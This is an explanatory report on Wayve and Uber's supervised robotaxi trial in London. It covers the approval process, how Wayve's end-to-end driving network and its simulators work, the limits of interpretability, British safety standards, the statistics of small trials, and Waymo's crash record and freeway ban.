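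Anonymous sources blamed TfL, telling the Financial Times that it had refused to produce the guidelines companies needed to launch in London. Kersley interviewed current and former TfL insiders, companies and researchers, and found a more complicated story involving infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a Green Party power struggle at City Hall. TfL's reply to the claim about guidelines, if it gave one, has not been widely reported.

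The law makes the simplest version of that claim hard to believe. TfL has no legal duty to publish guidelines, and it can't block a formal request by ignoring it, because silence counts as consent after six weeks. If VCA was ready to list a company's car and DVSA was satisfied with its service, TfL could block it only by refusing openly and giving reasons.

TfL could have caused a delay without ever receiving a request if it would not tell companies its requirements in advance. In the government's outline of the process, the local authority explains its requirements before the company submits its form. A company spends a lot of money on its application and gets one yes-or-no answer from TfL, with no specific right of appeal, so it would be reckless to apply without knowing what TfL wanted. Without that explanation, companies may have held back.

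The national timetable was also tight:

- The guidance for applicants came out on 31 March 2026.
- Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 23 April.
- The regulations took effect on 15 May.
- The House of Lords committee that examines such rules drew them to the House's special attention in the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *2nd Report* (2026), published on 22 May, a week after they took effect.

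A company that applied on the first possible day would have had less than four months before Uber and Wayve's launch to complete a process no one had used before. The government could not say how long an application would take and warned that times would vary a lot from case to case.

The unfinished first stage supports the same conclusion. The Next Web describes it as part of DVSA's process, which comes before the formal request to TfL. An operator that had not completed it might have been waiting for TfL's advice, or might equally have lacked enough evidence that its car could drive safely alone. Outsiders cannot tell which, because neither the companies nor the agencies have published any applications or assessments.

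The October report from the London Assembly Transport Committee has a chapter on criteria for consent, which TfL could use as a basis for the missing guidelines but does not have to adopt. The chapter covers the mayor's transport strategy, road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and the emergency services.

Companies may also be in less of a hurry than ministers. A permit granted in spring 2027 for 12 to 18 months would expire in 2028, after the full Act is due to take effect. The holder would have to prepare for a new system of authorisation and operator licensing almost as soon as it had the permit. Wayve, which plans to offer its driverless service in Nissans that are not yet on London's roads, might reasonably decide to wait and apply only under the full Act.

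## How does Wayve's software drive the car?

Wayve's engineers trained one large neural network to turn sensor data into driving, an approach called end-to-end learning. Nobody at Wayve wrote a rule telling the car to stop for pedestrians. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values. Much of the training consists of comparing the network's output with what a human driver did in the same situation, and adjusting the values until the two are close.

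Wayve has published much more about its simulators than about the AI Driver, so outsiders have to infer how the London cars work from interviews, test rides and the field's standard methods.

### What the car can sense

James reports that the licensed Mustangs carry surround cameras and radar. Cameras can pick up traffic lights, road markings and the direction a pedestrian is facing. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections to find an object's distance and speed, even in darkness or fog.

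The cars appear to have no lidar, the laser sensor that Waymo uses to measure distance. *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (Dickmann, 2025) reports that a Mach-E Wayve was testing near Stuttgart had none either. Dickmann, an engineering consultant with two decades in automated driving, found that the car's radar pointed mainly forwards. Its computer, a rack of Nvidia chips, fitted under the boot floor and left room for luggage.

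Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future* reports Wayve's claim that its sensors cost $1,000 to $2,000 per car, while estimates for converting one of Waymo's Jaguars start at around $30,000. The comparison is rough because Wayve supplied the first figure and Waymo has never confirmed the second.

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, thinks cameras alone can match a human driver, but that other sensors are needed to prevent some of the remaining accidents. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says cameras and radar all around the car, plus a lidar at the front, make a good platform for driverless cars. If the Mustangs really have no lidar, they don't meet that description, which is another reason to expect the driverless fleet to use different cars.

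### One pedestrian at a zebra crossing

Suppose a Mustang is travelling along a London street at 20 mph, and a woman is about to step onto a zebra crossing ahead. What happens next is probably something like this:

1. The cameras and radar record the scene. Wayve's network has to process tens of millions of numbers ten times a second, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. At 20 mph the car moves about 90 centimetres between one round and the next.
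2. The first layers of the network compress those numbers into a much smaller set that keeps what matters for driving. If the input includes the previous few images, this set can reflect the fact that the woman is walking towards the kerb and not just standing near it.
3. The later layers output a planned path, meaning the car's position and speed over the next few seconds. Here the path runs straight ahead, slows and ends short of the crossing.
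4. Control software converts the path into a steering angle and a braking force. A tenth of a second later, everything starts again with new images.

None of these steps has to produce the word "pedestrian", or a statement that the car must give way to her.

Dickmann saw the German car handle a harder version of this, when a family stepped onto a crossing on a multi-lane road while another vehicle partly blocked the view. The car began to slow before the whole crossing was visible, matched the vehicle in front as it slowed, and did not brake sharply. The drive took place on one morning without rain or low sun, which Dickmann notes would both be critical tests for a system that depends so heavily on cameras.

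Wayve's system also produces a "safety map" of how the traffic is developing and uses it to identify safe paths, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Wayve does not seem to have explained publicly whether this map is part of the same network or a separate check that could catch some of the network's mistakes.

### Learning by copying people

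Training a network to copy human drivers needs a measure of how far it is from doing so. Engineers call this the loss. Wayve has not published the one it uses, but the simplest textbook version is:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ‖f(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

Here oᵢ is what the sensors recorded at moment i, aᵢ is the path the human driver then took, and f(oᵢ; θ) is the path the network produces when its adjustable values are θ. The formula squares the distance between the two paths and averages the squares over all N recorded moments. Training changes θ a little at a time to make this average smaller.

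If the human stopped two metres before the zebra crossing and the network's path stops one metre before it, the one-metre error adds 1 to the loss. A path that ends two metres past the line is four metres out and adds 16. Over enough crossings, the network keeps its loss lowest by stopping in the right place.

This version of the loss has obvious faults. It gives a path one metre too far to the left the same penalty whether there is an empty verge or a cyclist on that side. And if half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the lowest average loss goes straight into the obstacle. Developers can address the second problem by having the network produce several possible paths, with a probability for each.

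Copying also needs a lot of examples. Ingenia reports that Wayve trains on tens of petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Much of it comes from Wayve's own professional drivers and safety drivers, and some comes from delivery vans run by Asda, Ocado and DPD. Most of what a delivery van records is dull, so Wayve uses software to find unusual events and situations the AI Driver handles badly, then trains more heavily on those.

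### Why small mistakes grow

A network that copies human drivers well on recordings can still drive badly. The recorded drivers mostly drove properly, so the data contains few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb at an odd angle. If a small steering error puts the car there, the scene will be unlike those the network trained on. Its next output is then likely to be worse, and could move the car into an even less familiar position.

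Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second, and on familiar road one in 10,000 is bad. Over a minute it makes 600 decisions, so it averages 0.06 bad ones if it always recovers immediately. In the worst case, the first bad decision puts the car in a position so unfamiliar that every later decision is bad too. The average then rises to about 18, roughly 300 times as many.

If ε is the chance of a first mistake at each step and T is the number of steps, a driver that recovers from mistakes makes about εT bad decisions. A driver that can't recover makes about εT²/2 in the worst case, as long as εT is small. Real cars fall somewhere in between, so a low error rate on recorded data is a poor guide to how a car will behave over a whole journey.

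The network can also lower its loss by learning the wrong thing. In recordings, a stationary car was nearly always stationary a moment earlier. A network that can tell what the car was just doing may learn to repeat it and pay little attention to the traffic light. It would score well on the recordings but stay stopped at a green light. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), by KE:SAI, the developers of a freely available driving model, calls this the copycat problem and lists it as one of the two key challenges for their training method. The paper is from November, so Wayve's field is still dealing with the problem.

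### Teaching the software to recover

The most direct remedy is to collect examples of recovery. When a safety driver takes over from a car that is heading into a dangerous situation, the recording shows how a person responded from the kind of position that the software's driving can lead to. The London service should produce some of these recordings, although 15 cars will add little to a collection measured in petabytes.

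Reinforcement learning, unlike copying, does not need a human example for every situation. The software tries an action and receives a numerical reward or penalty, perhaps a small reward for making progress, a small penalty for harsh braking and a very large one for hitting someone. Training then looks for values of θ that give the highest expected total, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, over a whole drive. This total includes the later consequences of an early mistake, which the copying loss leaves out. The rewards are hard to choose, because the car may not pull out at a junction if the penalties are too heavy and may force its way in if they are too light.

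Wayve started with this method. Ingenia describes an early demonstration in which a car learned to drive in a day from camera images, with a safety driver occasionally correcting it. In 2018 the company also built a tiny simulator with 100,000 adjustable values and used it to train a driving system by reinforcement learning. The simulator predicted pictures of the road that were only 30 pixels by 3. Wayve has not made public how much of the present AI Driver's training works this way.

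Letting a car learn from thousands of real collisions would be too dangerous, so most reinforcement learning for driving has to happen in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a fuller account of that company's method. Waymo trains its software in simulated traffic, using rewards and penalties. Another model searches records of real trips for poor driving, and Waymo turns those cases into better examples for the next round of training.

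Waymo also argues that test drives with a human at the wheel cannot replace driverless experience. The company has an interest in saying so, since it has far more of that experience than anyone in London. But the argument fits the problem of growing mistakes, because a good safety driver takes over before a situation gets really bad, and the car never records what its software would have done next.

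### How different is this from Waymo?

The older way to build a self-driving car is to divide the job into modules. A perception module finds a woman at a crossing and labels her as a pedestrian 20 metres away. A prediction module estimates that she will step into the road. A planning module applies a rule about giving way and chooses where to stop, and a control module brakes. A detailed map, made in advance, gives the exact positions of the crossing and its stop line.

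Engineers can inspect the data that passes between the modules. If the car fails to stop, they can check whether the perception module missed the woman, the prediction module forecast that she would wait or the planner applied the wrong rule. The drawback is that each module passes on only what its designers thought to include. If the perception module reports only a position and a speed, the planner has no way to account for the woman looking at her phone.

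The maps and rules also take work in every new place. Dickmann, who took part in a well-known automated drive by Mercedes-Benz in 2013, says systems that rely on them produced impressive demonstrations, but that developers had to redo part of the engineering and the safety case for each new region or type of vehicle.

Today's Waymo cars instead use a large learned model whose parts train together, so training can use errors in the final driving to correct the early processing of images. One part combines data from cameras, lidar and radar for quick reactions. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, helps with rare scenes that require some general knowledge, such as a burning vehicle beside a technically clear lane. A third predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Because the full models are too big to run in a car, Waymo trains smaller ones to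 imitate them.

Waymo has kept from the older design a set of explicit objects, road features and maps that engineers and other software can check. A separate layer in the car checks the path before the car follows it. Waymo told Reuters, in the article Claims Journal carried, that it still needs hand-written rules and maps because an end-to-end model alone cannot guarantee safety across a large service.

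| | Older modular design | Waymo now | Wayve in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main driving software | Separate modules, many hand-written rules | Large learned model with connected parts | One large learned model |
| Detailed maps made in advance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sensors | Varies, often with lidar | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras and radar |
| Check on the planned path | Rules in the planner | Separate validation layer | "Safety map", details unpublished |

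Kendall says that adding hard rules to a learned system often gives "the worst of both worlds", or at least more cost and complexity. He also says that Wayve can't rely on more data alone to remove errors, and that it designs the system's architecture for safety. The two companies therefore agree on more than the labels suggest, but they disagree about whether a learned driver needs a detailed map and a separate check that people can read.

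### GAIA: a simulator that learns from video

GAIA is Wayve's family of world models, programs that predict how a scene will change. They generate realistic video of driving, which Wayve can use to train and test the separate software that drives the car.

The first version appeared in *GAIA-1* (2023). *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that this version converted video into tokens, or small coded units, and predicted the next ones much as a language model predicts text. Users could influence the generated video with text or the car's actions.

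Wayve's researchers described the next version in much more detail. The model that Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GAIA-2*, built can take in:

- the car's speed and how sharply it is turning
- the position, size and direction of other road users
- the country, weather and time of day
- the road layout, including lanes, speed limits, crossings and traffic lights
- earlier video, or a text description of the scene.

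It generates video from up to five cameras at once, at a resolution of 448 by 960 pixels, and places the same car or cyclist correctly in each view. Given only an instruction to slow to a stop, it once generated a street in which the car pulled up behind a London taxi.

GAIA-2 has two parts. The first compresses video by a factor of 384. The second, a network with 8.4 billion adjustable values, learns to produce compressed video from random noise. During training, it receives a blend of real compressed video x and noise ε, given by τx + (1 − τ)ε, where τ is between 0 and 1. It estimates the difference, v = x − ε, and the loss is the average of ‖v̂ − v‖², where v̂ is its estimate. To make a new scene, it starts from pure noise and moves towards a plausible video in 50 steps.

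Wayve trained it on about 25 million two-second clips from Britain, the United States and Germany, nearly 14,000 hours in total. The company kept some areas out of the training data for testing. It measured how closely generated images and movement resembled real ones, and whether other road users appeared in the positions specified. All the scores improved during training.

Those tests measure the quality of the video, not whether a car drives better after training on it. The survey *World Models* (2026) still lists that as a key open question for driving.

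A simulator should be most useful for rare dangers, but these are also the situations in which it is hardest to trust. GAIA-2 can simulate a car steering into oncoming traffic, and in one example the oncoming driver swerves out of the way. A real driver might have braked or frozen instead, and the training data probably contains few such moments. If the simulated drivers are unusually alert, software that practises against them might learn to take too many risks.

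The latest version, GAIA-3, came out in December 2025. It has 15 billion parameters and about ten times as much training data as GAIA-2, according to EVMagz. It is mainly for testing the AI Driver. Engineers can alter the danger, weather or camera positions in a scene to see whether the driving changes. Wayve says early studies found that simulated tests closely matched results on the road, and that the share of synthetic tests it had to reject fell fivefold, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

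A close match with road results is the evidence that GAIA-2 lacked. But Wayve does not appear to have published a GAIA-3 paper, so outsiders cannot tell how many tests it ran or how close the match was in dangerous situations. Policymakers also lack an adequate benchmark for judging world models in safety-critical use, according to Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*.

A learned simulator no longer sets Wayve apart, because Waymo has one too. Waymo (2026) describes a version efficient enough to run long scenes at large scale.

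Kendall also credits world models for some of the car's behaviour, such as edging forward at a junction where something blocks the view. That is plausible, but careful human drivers do the same thing and Wayve trains on recordings of them, so the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the car is predicting hidden traffic or copying those drivers.

### LINGO: a driver that can describe what it is doing

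LINGO connects driving with language. According to NVIDIA's *Riding the Wayve of AV 2.0, Driven by Generative AI*, it takes in camera images and words, and LINGO-2, a version from before 2025, can output driving actions and an explanation of them. A passenger might ask what the car treats as risky, or tell it to drive more gently.

Wayve says the work may improve the network, because text about driving carries information that video lacks, and could let engineers or regulators question the system about a decision. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve's demonstrations had run on computers outside the car because those in current cars were not powerful enough. He said the next generation of Nvidia hardware would be. Wayve has announced nothing to indicate that LINGO is driving or talking in the London Mustangs.

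LINGO's explanations need to be tested for accuracy. If the car brakes and the system reports "I am slowing for the pedestrian", that may be the real cause, or it may be what a person would typically say in that scene. Engineers could check by removing the pedestrian from a simulated version of the scene and seeing whether the car still brakes. Wayve does not seem to have published results from a test like that. Until it does, LINGO's explanations are useful clues for engineers but weak evidence for a court or regulator.

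### Does it work in a new city?

Because Wayve doesn't need detailed maps, it says it can move to new places quickly. In its February funding announcement, published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Wayve said it had driven "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities in one year. Zero-shot means that the software had not trained on data from those cities.

Wayve's software was better prepared for some stops on the tour than for others. Wayve's slides label Minato, in Tokyo, as having no earlier data, but Seattle and Vancouver as having "sparse data". Training in one American city also covers much of what the car will encounter in another.

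Kendall said in an interview with Sequoia Capital that when Wayve expanded from Britain to the United States, it needed "hundreds of hours" of local data to get within 10% of its best performance. If that meant 500 hours, ten cars driving eight hours a day could collect it in about a week. Wayve needed less data in Germany because the software had already learned to drive on the right, though it had to unlearn turning right at a red light. In Tokyo, Wayve went from its first drive to demonstrations for journalists in four months, with a vehicle that was also new to it.

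That is impressively fast, and EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reasonably calls the data "minimal", given the petabytes Wayve started with. But the software needed local data before it drove nearly as well in a new country as it did at home, which undercuts the strongest reading of "zero-shot", even though it could drive there straight away.

Kendall says measures of safety and smoothness were almost uniform across countries, and that the problems came from navigation, foreign-language signs and local driving customs. He did not give the scores, and Wayve has not published how often safety drivers took over in each city. Without those figures, the 500 cities show only that the system can operate in many places under supervision, not that it could operate unsupervised in any of them. Being within 10% on an average score could also hide a serious weakness in one rare situation.

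The claim matters more to Wayve's plans to sell software to carmakers than to passengers in London. Wayve has tested in London for years, so its software should need to adapt less there than in any other city.

### Can anyone check what it has learned?

Nissan plans to use Wayve's system and calls it the "most advanced", but Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Dickmann expects this to be the hardest issue for end-to-end systems when they need approval in Europe.

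The earlier example of a Wayve car turning into a cyclist in Camden shows the problem. If the car were modular, its records might show that perception never detected her. The records of an end-to-end car would contain the images that went in, the path that came out and a huge quantity of numbers in between, none of which represents "cyclist" on its own. There would also be no specific line of code that made the car turn.

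Wayve argues, in part, that the objection is out of date. Kendall accepts that it was reasonable five or ten years ago, but says engineers now have good tools for studying these networks. With a simulator like GAIA, they could replay the turn with the cyclist further forward, in brighter clothing or absent, and find out which changes make the car wait. That might identify the cause of one collision fairly well, but it would not rule out the same fault in situations nobody thought to simulate.

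Kendall also calls it "naive" to expect that a complex intelligent machine's actions can each be traced to one line of code. He has a point, since people can't fully explain their own driving either, and the driving test examines what they do on the road. But examiners can take for granted that a person who passes has a lifetime's experience of how objects and other people behave, which they can't assume of a neural network that drives well for 40 minutes.

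Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, argues that readable rules offer less protection than they seem to. He says a rule-based system "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee, whereas people stay safe by becoming more cautious when they do not know what comes next. This argument favours Wayve only if its network also becomes more cautious in unfamiliar scenes, and the problem of growing mistakes is a reason to doubt that it always will. Wayve could measure this and publish the results.

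Khastgir, the Warwick safety researcher, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop, but that he "wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other". Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said Wayve's way of handling unusual situations was only one of several that might work. He expects safe driverless cars to take at least a decade to spread across the United States.

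One partial answer is to inspect the training data instead of the network. In October 2025, Khastgir's department and Wayve published a framework that offers a standard way to test datasets for self-driving vehicles, described in the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025). Such a test could reveal, for instance, that a dataset has hardly any zebra crossings at night, which would be a good reason to distrust the car there. Even with plenty of examples, the network might not learn the right lesson from them.

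Fixing a fault is harder too. In a modular car, an engineer may be able to correct one rule and test the situations in which it applies. Wayve would normally have to retrain the network, and retraining it to drive better at zebra crossings could also change how it drives at roundabouts. Each fix therefore has to be tested in a wide range of situations.

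## What is known about how safe the cars are?

Outsiders know very little about how safe the cars now in London are. Wayve and Uber do not appear to have published how far the cars have driven, how many collisions they have had or how often safety drivers take over. The best evidence that robotaxis can be safer than human drivers comes from Waymo's driverless cars in American cities, which use different software and sensors from Wayve's. Even if the London trial ends without an injury, 15 cars cannot cover enough miles in a year to show that they are as safe as the average British driver.

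### The legal standard

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Transport Secretary must prepare a statement of safety principles for judging whether a car can drive itself. The statement must aim to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make British roads safer. The Department for Transport published a draft in its June consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the minimum standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one.

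None of this applies to the Mustangs while a safety driver is responsible for them, but it would matter once Wayve wanted to remove the driver.

A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The government has not quantified the difference, and British collision data suggest only a rough, wide range. In 2025, police recorded alcohol as a factor in 13% of fatal collisions, drugs in 12% and mobile phones in 3%, according to road.cc, so preventing all of those collisions would cut fatal collisions by at most 28%. The Department for Transport counts human error as a factor in 88% of all collisions recorded in 2020. Careful drivers make errors too, so the standard presumably lies somewhere between those figures.

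People have been arguing about it for years. The Law Commissions consulted on three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average driver.

Everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general but agreed on little else. The Commissions left the choice to ministers. When the last government proposed the first option, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% were opposed.

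Densham, Cycling UK's policy manager, asks in *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe* whether "competent" is too low a standard. He suggests that the software should be able to pass a driving test without even a minor fault. In their replies to the government, developers said that nobody has defined a higher standard or knows how to measure one, and that trying to enforce it would delay cars that could already prevent injuries.

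Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected the idea, partly because British trials will be too small to show whether a car has met such a target. Local collision records are also unreliable in places, and collision figures are available only after the regulator has approved a car and it is on the road.

The draft instead contains ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding to emergency services. Examiners can test for these in advance, which makes them a sensible basis for approving a car. But a car could pass its tests and still have a dangerous fault that appears once in a million miles. The government would have to find that fault by monitoring the cars after approval.

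### What Wayve and Uber have published

At the launch, Uber called safety "a top priority" and gave a general assurance about the self-driving cars on its network. To judge the cars themselves, an outsider would need at least:

- the miles driven with the software in control, for each version of the software
- the types of road and times of day
- every collision, including minor ones, with an account of what happened
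- every takeover by a safety driver, the reason for it, and what the car would probably have done otherwise.

Counting how often safety drivers take over would not help much in judging how safe the cars are. A nervous driver may take over more often than a relaxed one, and a takeover that saved someone's life would count the same as one that prevented no collision. Companies can also reduce the count by choosing easier routes or telling drivers to wait longer before taking over.

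Wayve keeps its mileage private, which is common among self-driving car companies. In the United States, companies must report crashes involving self-driving cars but not the miles they drive, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had volunteered its driverless mileage.

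Permit holders in Britain must publish reports, which should help show how safe the cars are. But Khastgir, the Warwick safety researcher, warned in the university's *Expert comment on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026) that without a standard format for the data, operators could produce an "inconsistent evidence base".

No news organisation seems to have reported an injury or collision involving the London service between its launch and early December. The closest thing to a reported incident is a cab driver's account, published in The Irish Times, of two autonomous cars that got stuck face to face near Tower Bridge until their safety drivers took over. The article did not name the operator. It appeared on launch day, so the incident must have happened during testing. The lack of news is only weak evidence that nothing has happened, since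 newspapers would probably not report a scraped wing mirror.

### How much would a year without injuries prove?

Suppose 15 cars each drive 100 miles a day for a year. Together they cover 547,500 miles. Suppose also that they injure nobody.

If injuries happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

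e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

If the cars drove 547,500 miles in a year without an injury, the 95% upper bound on their injury rate would be one per 182,500 miles. At any higher rate, the chance of a year without injuries would be less than 5%. The result would not rule out any lower rate.

British roads are much safer than that. TRL (2026), a transport research organisation, reports official 2025 totals of 127,883 casualties, including 29,918 people killed or seriously injured, of whom 1,538 died. Vehicles drove 342.6 billion miles that year, according to the Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2025*. Dividing the miles by each total gives the average distances below, and multiplying each average by three gives the distance Wayve would need to drive without such a casualty to match it.

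| Outcome | British average, 2025 | Clean miles needed | Time for 15 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported casualty | One per 2.7 million miles | 8 million | 15 years |
| Death or serious injury | One per 11.5 million miles | 34 million | 63 years |
| Death | One per 223 million miles | 668 million | 1,220 years |

Even if the cars injured no one for a year, their underlying injury rate could be up to 15 times the national rate. Average British drivers covering the same distance would have about an 82% chance of injuring no one, and drivers twice as dangerous would have a 66% chance.

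One injury would not prove much either. The true rate could still be anywhere from one injury per 10.7 million miles to one per 115,000, with a 5% chance of error at each end, and the British average falls within that range.

The comparison is rough. The official totals count people rather than collisions, and one collision can injure several people. But most collisions involve more than one vehicle, so an individual car's collision rate is higher than the total number of collisions divided by the total miles driven. These effects partly cancel out.

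The more serious problem is that the average covers the whole country. England's motorways and major A-roads carry 29% of British traffic, and they have fewer injuries per mile than city streets. If London's casualty rate were three times the national one, Wayve would need five years without a casualty instead of 15, which is still much longer than the trial.

If each car drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have covered about 140,000 miles between the launch and early December. If the cars injured nobody over that distance, their injury rate is below one per 47,000 miles, with 95% confidence.

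A larger fleet of about 220 cars could drive the 8 million miles in a year, although it would have to drive for longer if its cars injured anyone. No plausible fleet in London could soon drive enough miles to settle the question about deaths, so regulators will have to rely on evidence from less serious collisions, near misses and simulation.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has a far larger record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. By its calculations, they also had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, 93% fewer injuring pedestrians and 86% fewer injuring cyclists.

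Waymo made the comparison in four steps:

1. It counted every crash that allegedly injured someone, whoever was at fault, using the reports it must file with the American road safety regulator.
2. It took police crash reports and traffic estimates for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It gave more weight to the human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most.
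4. It raised the human injury figures, because the regulator estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes.

The correction in the last step increases Waymo's advantage, but most of the advantage remains without it. The human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction falls from 82% to about 74%.

Waymo has a stake in the results of its own safety analysis, but it publishes the data for others to check. IIHS did a separate analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read accounts of 736 crashes and judged that a person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

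The IIHS results varied by city. Waymo's police-reportable crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that figure is based on very little data. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it covers a longer period and counts only crashes with injuries.

The age of the cars explains little of Waymo's safety advantage. Its cars are newer than most, so some of the advantage could come from better brakes and airbags. But *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study in which Waymo, over 25.3 million miles, had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

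Other drivers seem to cause many of the crashes that remain. Waymo's reduction was 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A cautious robotaxi can do little about the driver behind it, though braking unexpectedly could make such crashes more likely.

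Critics have a stronger case about the human baseline. The baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not prove that the cars meet Britain's standard. Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo also cannot adjust the baseline for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

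The London Assembly's *How safe are Robocabs?* (2026) reports another objection, that self-driving cars have not driven enough miles to assess their safety. Waymo's cars have now driven enough to assess injuries but not deaths, and Waymo does not claim a reduction in fatal crashes considered separately. At the British average, 271.3 million miles of ordinary traffic would lead to only about 1.2 deaths, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would be little evidence that the cars reduce them.

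### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into a stretch of US Route 101 that was closed for construction, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes another incident, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Waymo said the construction incident involved no injuries or collisions.

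Waymo then suspended freeway trips in all its markets, not just California. This was the second time in 2026 that it had stopped freeway rides in the state over safety (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of November, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

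Waymo's crash figures leave out freeways, so the ban does not contradict them. But it shows that crash figures can miss dangerous mistakes. A car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anyone does not raise the injury rate, even if workers had to jump out of its way. Three cars also made the same mistake at the same closure, which can happen when cars share software.

British regulators could treat similar behaviour as a failure even if nobody is hurt, because the draft safety principles mention roadworks and instructions from emergency services.

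### Why Waymo's results don't apply to Wayve

Waymo's results do not show how often Wayve's software makes dangerous mistakes. The two companies' cars differ in their sensors, use of maps and checks on the planned path, and any of these differences could affect safety. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that Waymo's data come only from urban roads that it has mapped in advance.

The IIHS researchers limit their findings to the driverless vehicles they studied, and good results from one company do not show that another company's cars are safe. The researchers also counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, another American robotaxi company, but could not tell whether its cars were safer or more dangerous than Waymo's because they did not have Cruise's mileage.

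The streets are different too. Even among Waymo's cities, human drivers' injury crash rate ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

Waymo's injury rate can't be compared directly with Britain's national casualty rate. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million vehicle miles, nearly twice the figure of about 0.37 reported casualties on British roads. But the British figure includes motorways and misses injuries that nobody reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even a minor alleged injury on a city street. A fair comparison for London would need data on human drivers on the same streets, counted in the same way.

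Waymo has prepared specifically for London rather than assume that its American record is enough. According to Waymo, its staff drove tens of thousands of miles on London roads themselves before its software started driving there with specialists at the wheel. The company says it used the results of the staff's driving to train the software in a simulated London.

The draft British principles would similarly require a company that compares its cars with human drivers to use data that come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and follow the rules. A comparison with average drivers in Phoenix would meet neither requirement.

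Waymo's record is still useful to London because it shows that a driverless taxi service can have far fewer injury crashes than ordinary traffic, which was only a prediction ten years ago. Wayve could also use Waymo's method to measure its own safety, if it publishes its miles and crashes.

### What a supervised record measures

The London trial will measure the safety of the software and the safety driver together. Suppose the software alone would injure someone once every 100,000 miles, and the safety driver prevents 95% of those injuries. The service would then injure someone once every 2 million miles, not far from the British average. If Uber removed the safety driver and nothing else changed, the rate would rise to about 27 times the average.

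If the software makes dangerous mistakes at a rate of m per mile and the driver catches a share c of them, the observed injury rate is m(1 − c). The collision record gives only this combined rate, so excellent software with an inattentive driver could produce the same figure as poor software with an excellent driver.

Supervision can also make the software look worse than it is, because a safety driver might grab the wheel unnecessarily and cause a collision that the car would have avoided. To tell whether a takeover prevented a collision or caused one, Wayve would have to replay it in a simulator and estimate what the software would have done. That estimate would be only as reliable as the simulator. IIHS avoided the problem by excluding 25 police-reportable crashes involving supervised Waymo cars from its crash rate.

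Better software also makes the safety driver's job harder in one way. If the cars made one dangerous mistake per 100,000 miles, the London fleet would make five or six a year, but a single car driving 100 miles a day would make one about every 2.7 years. Its safety driver would have to stay ready for a mistake that might never happen during the trial.

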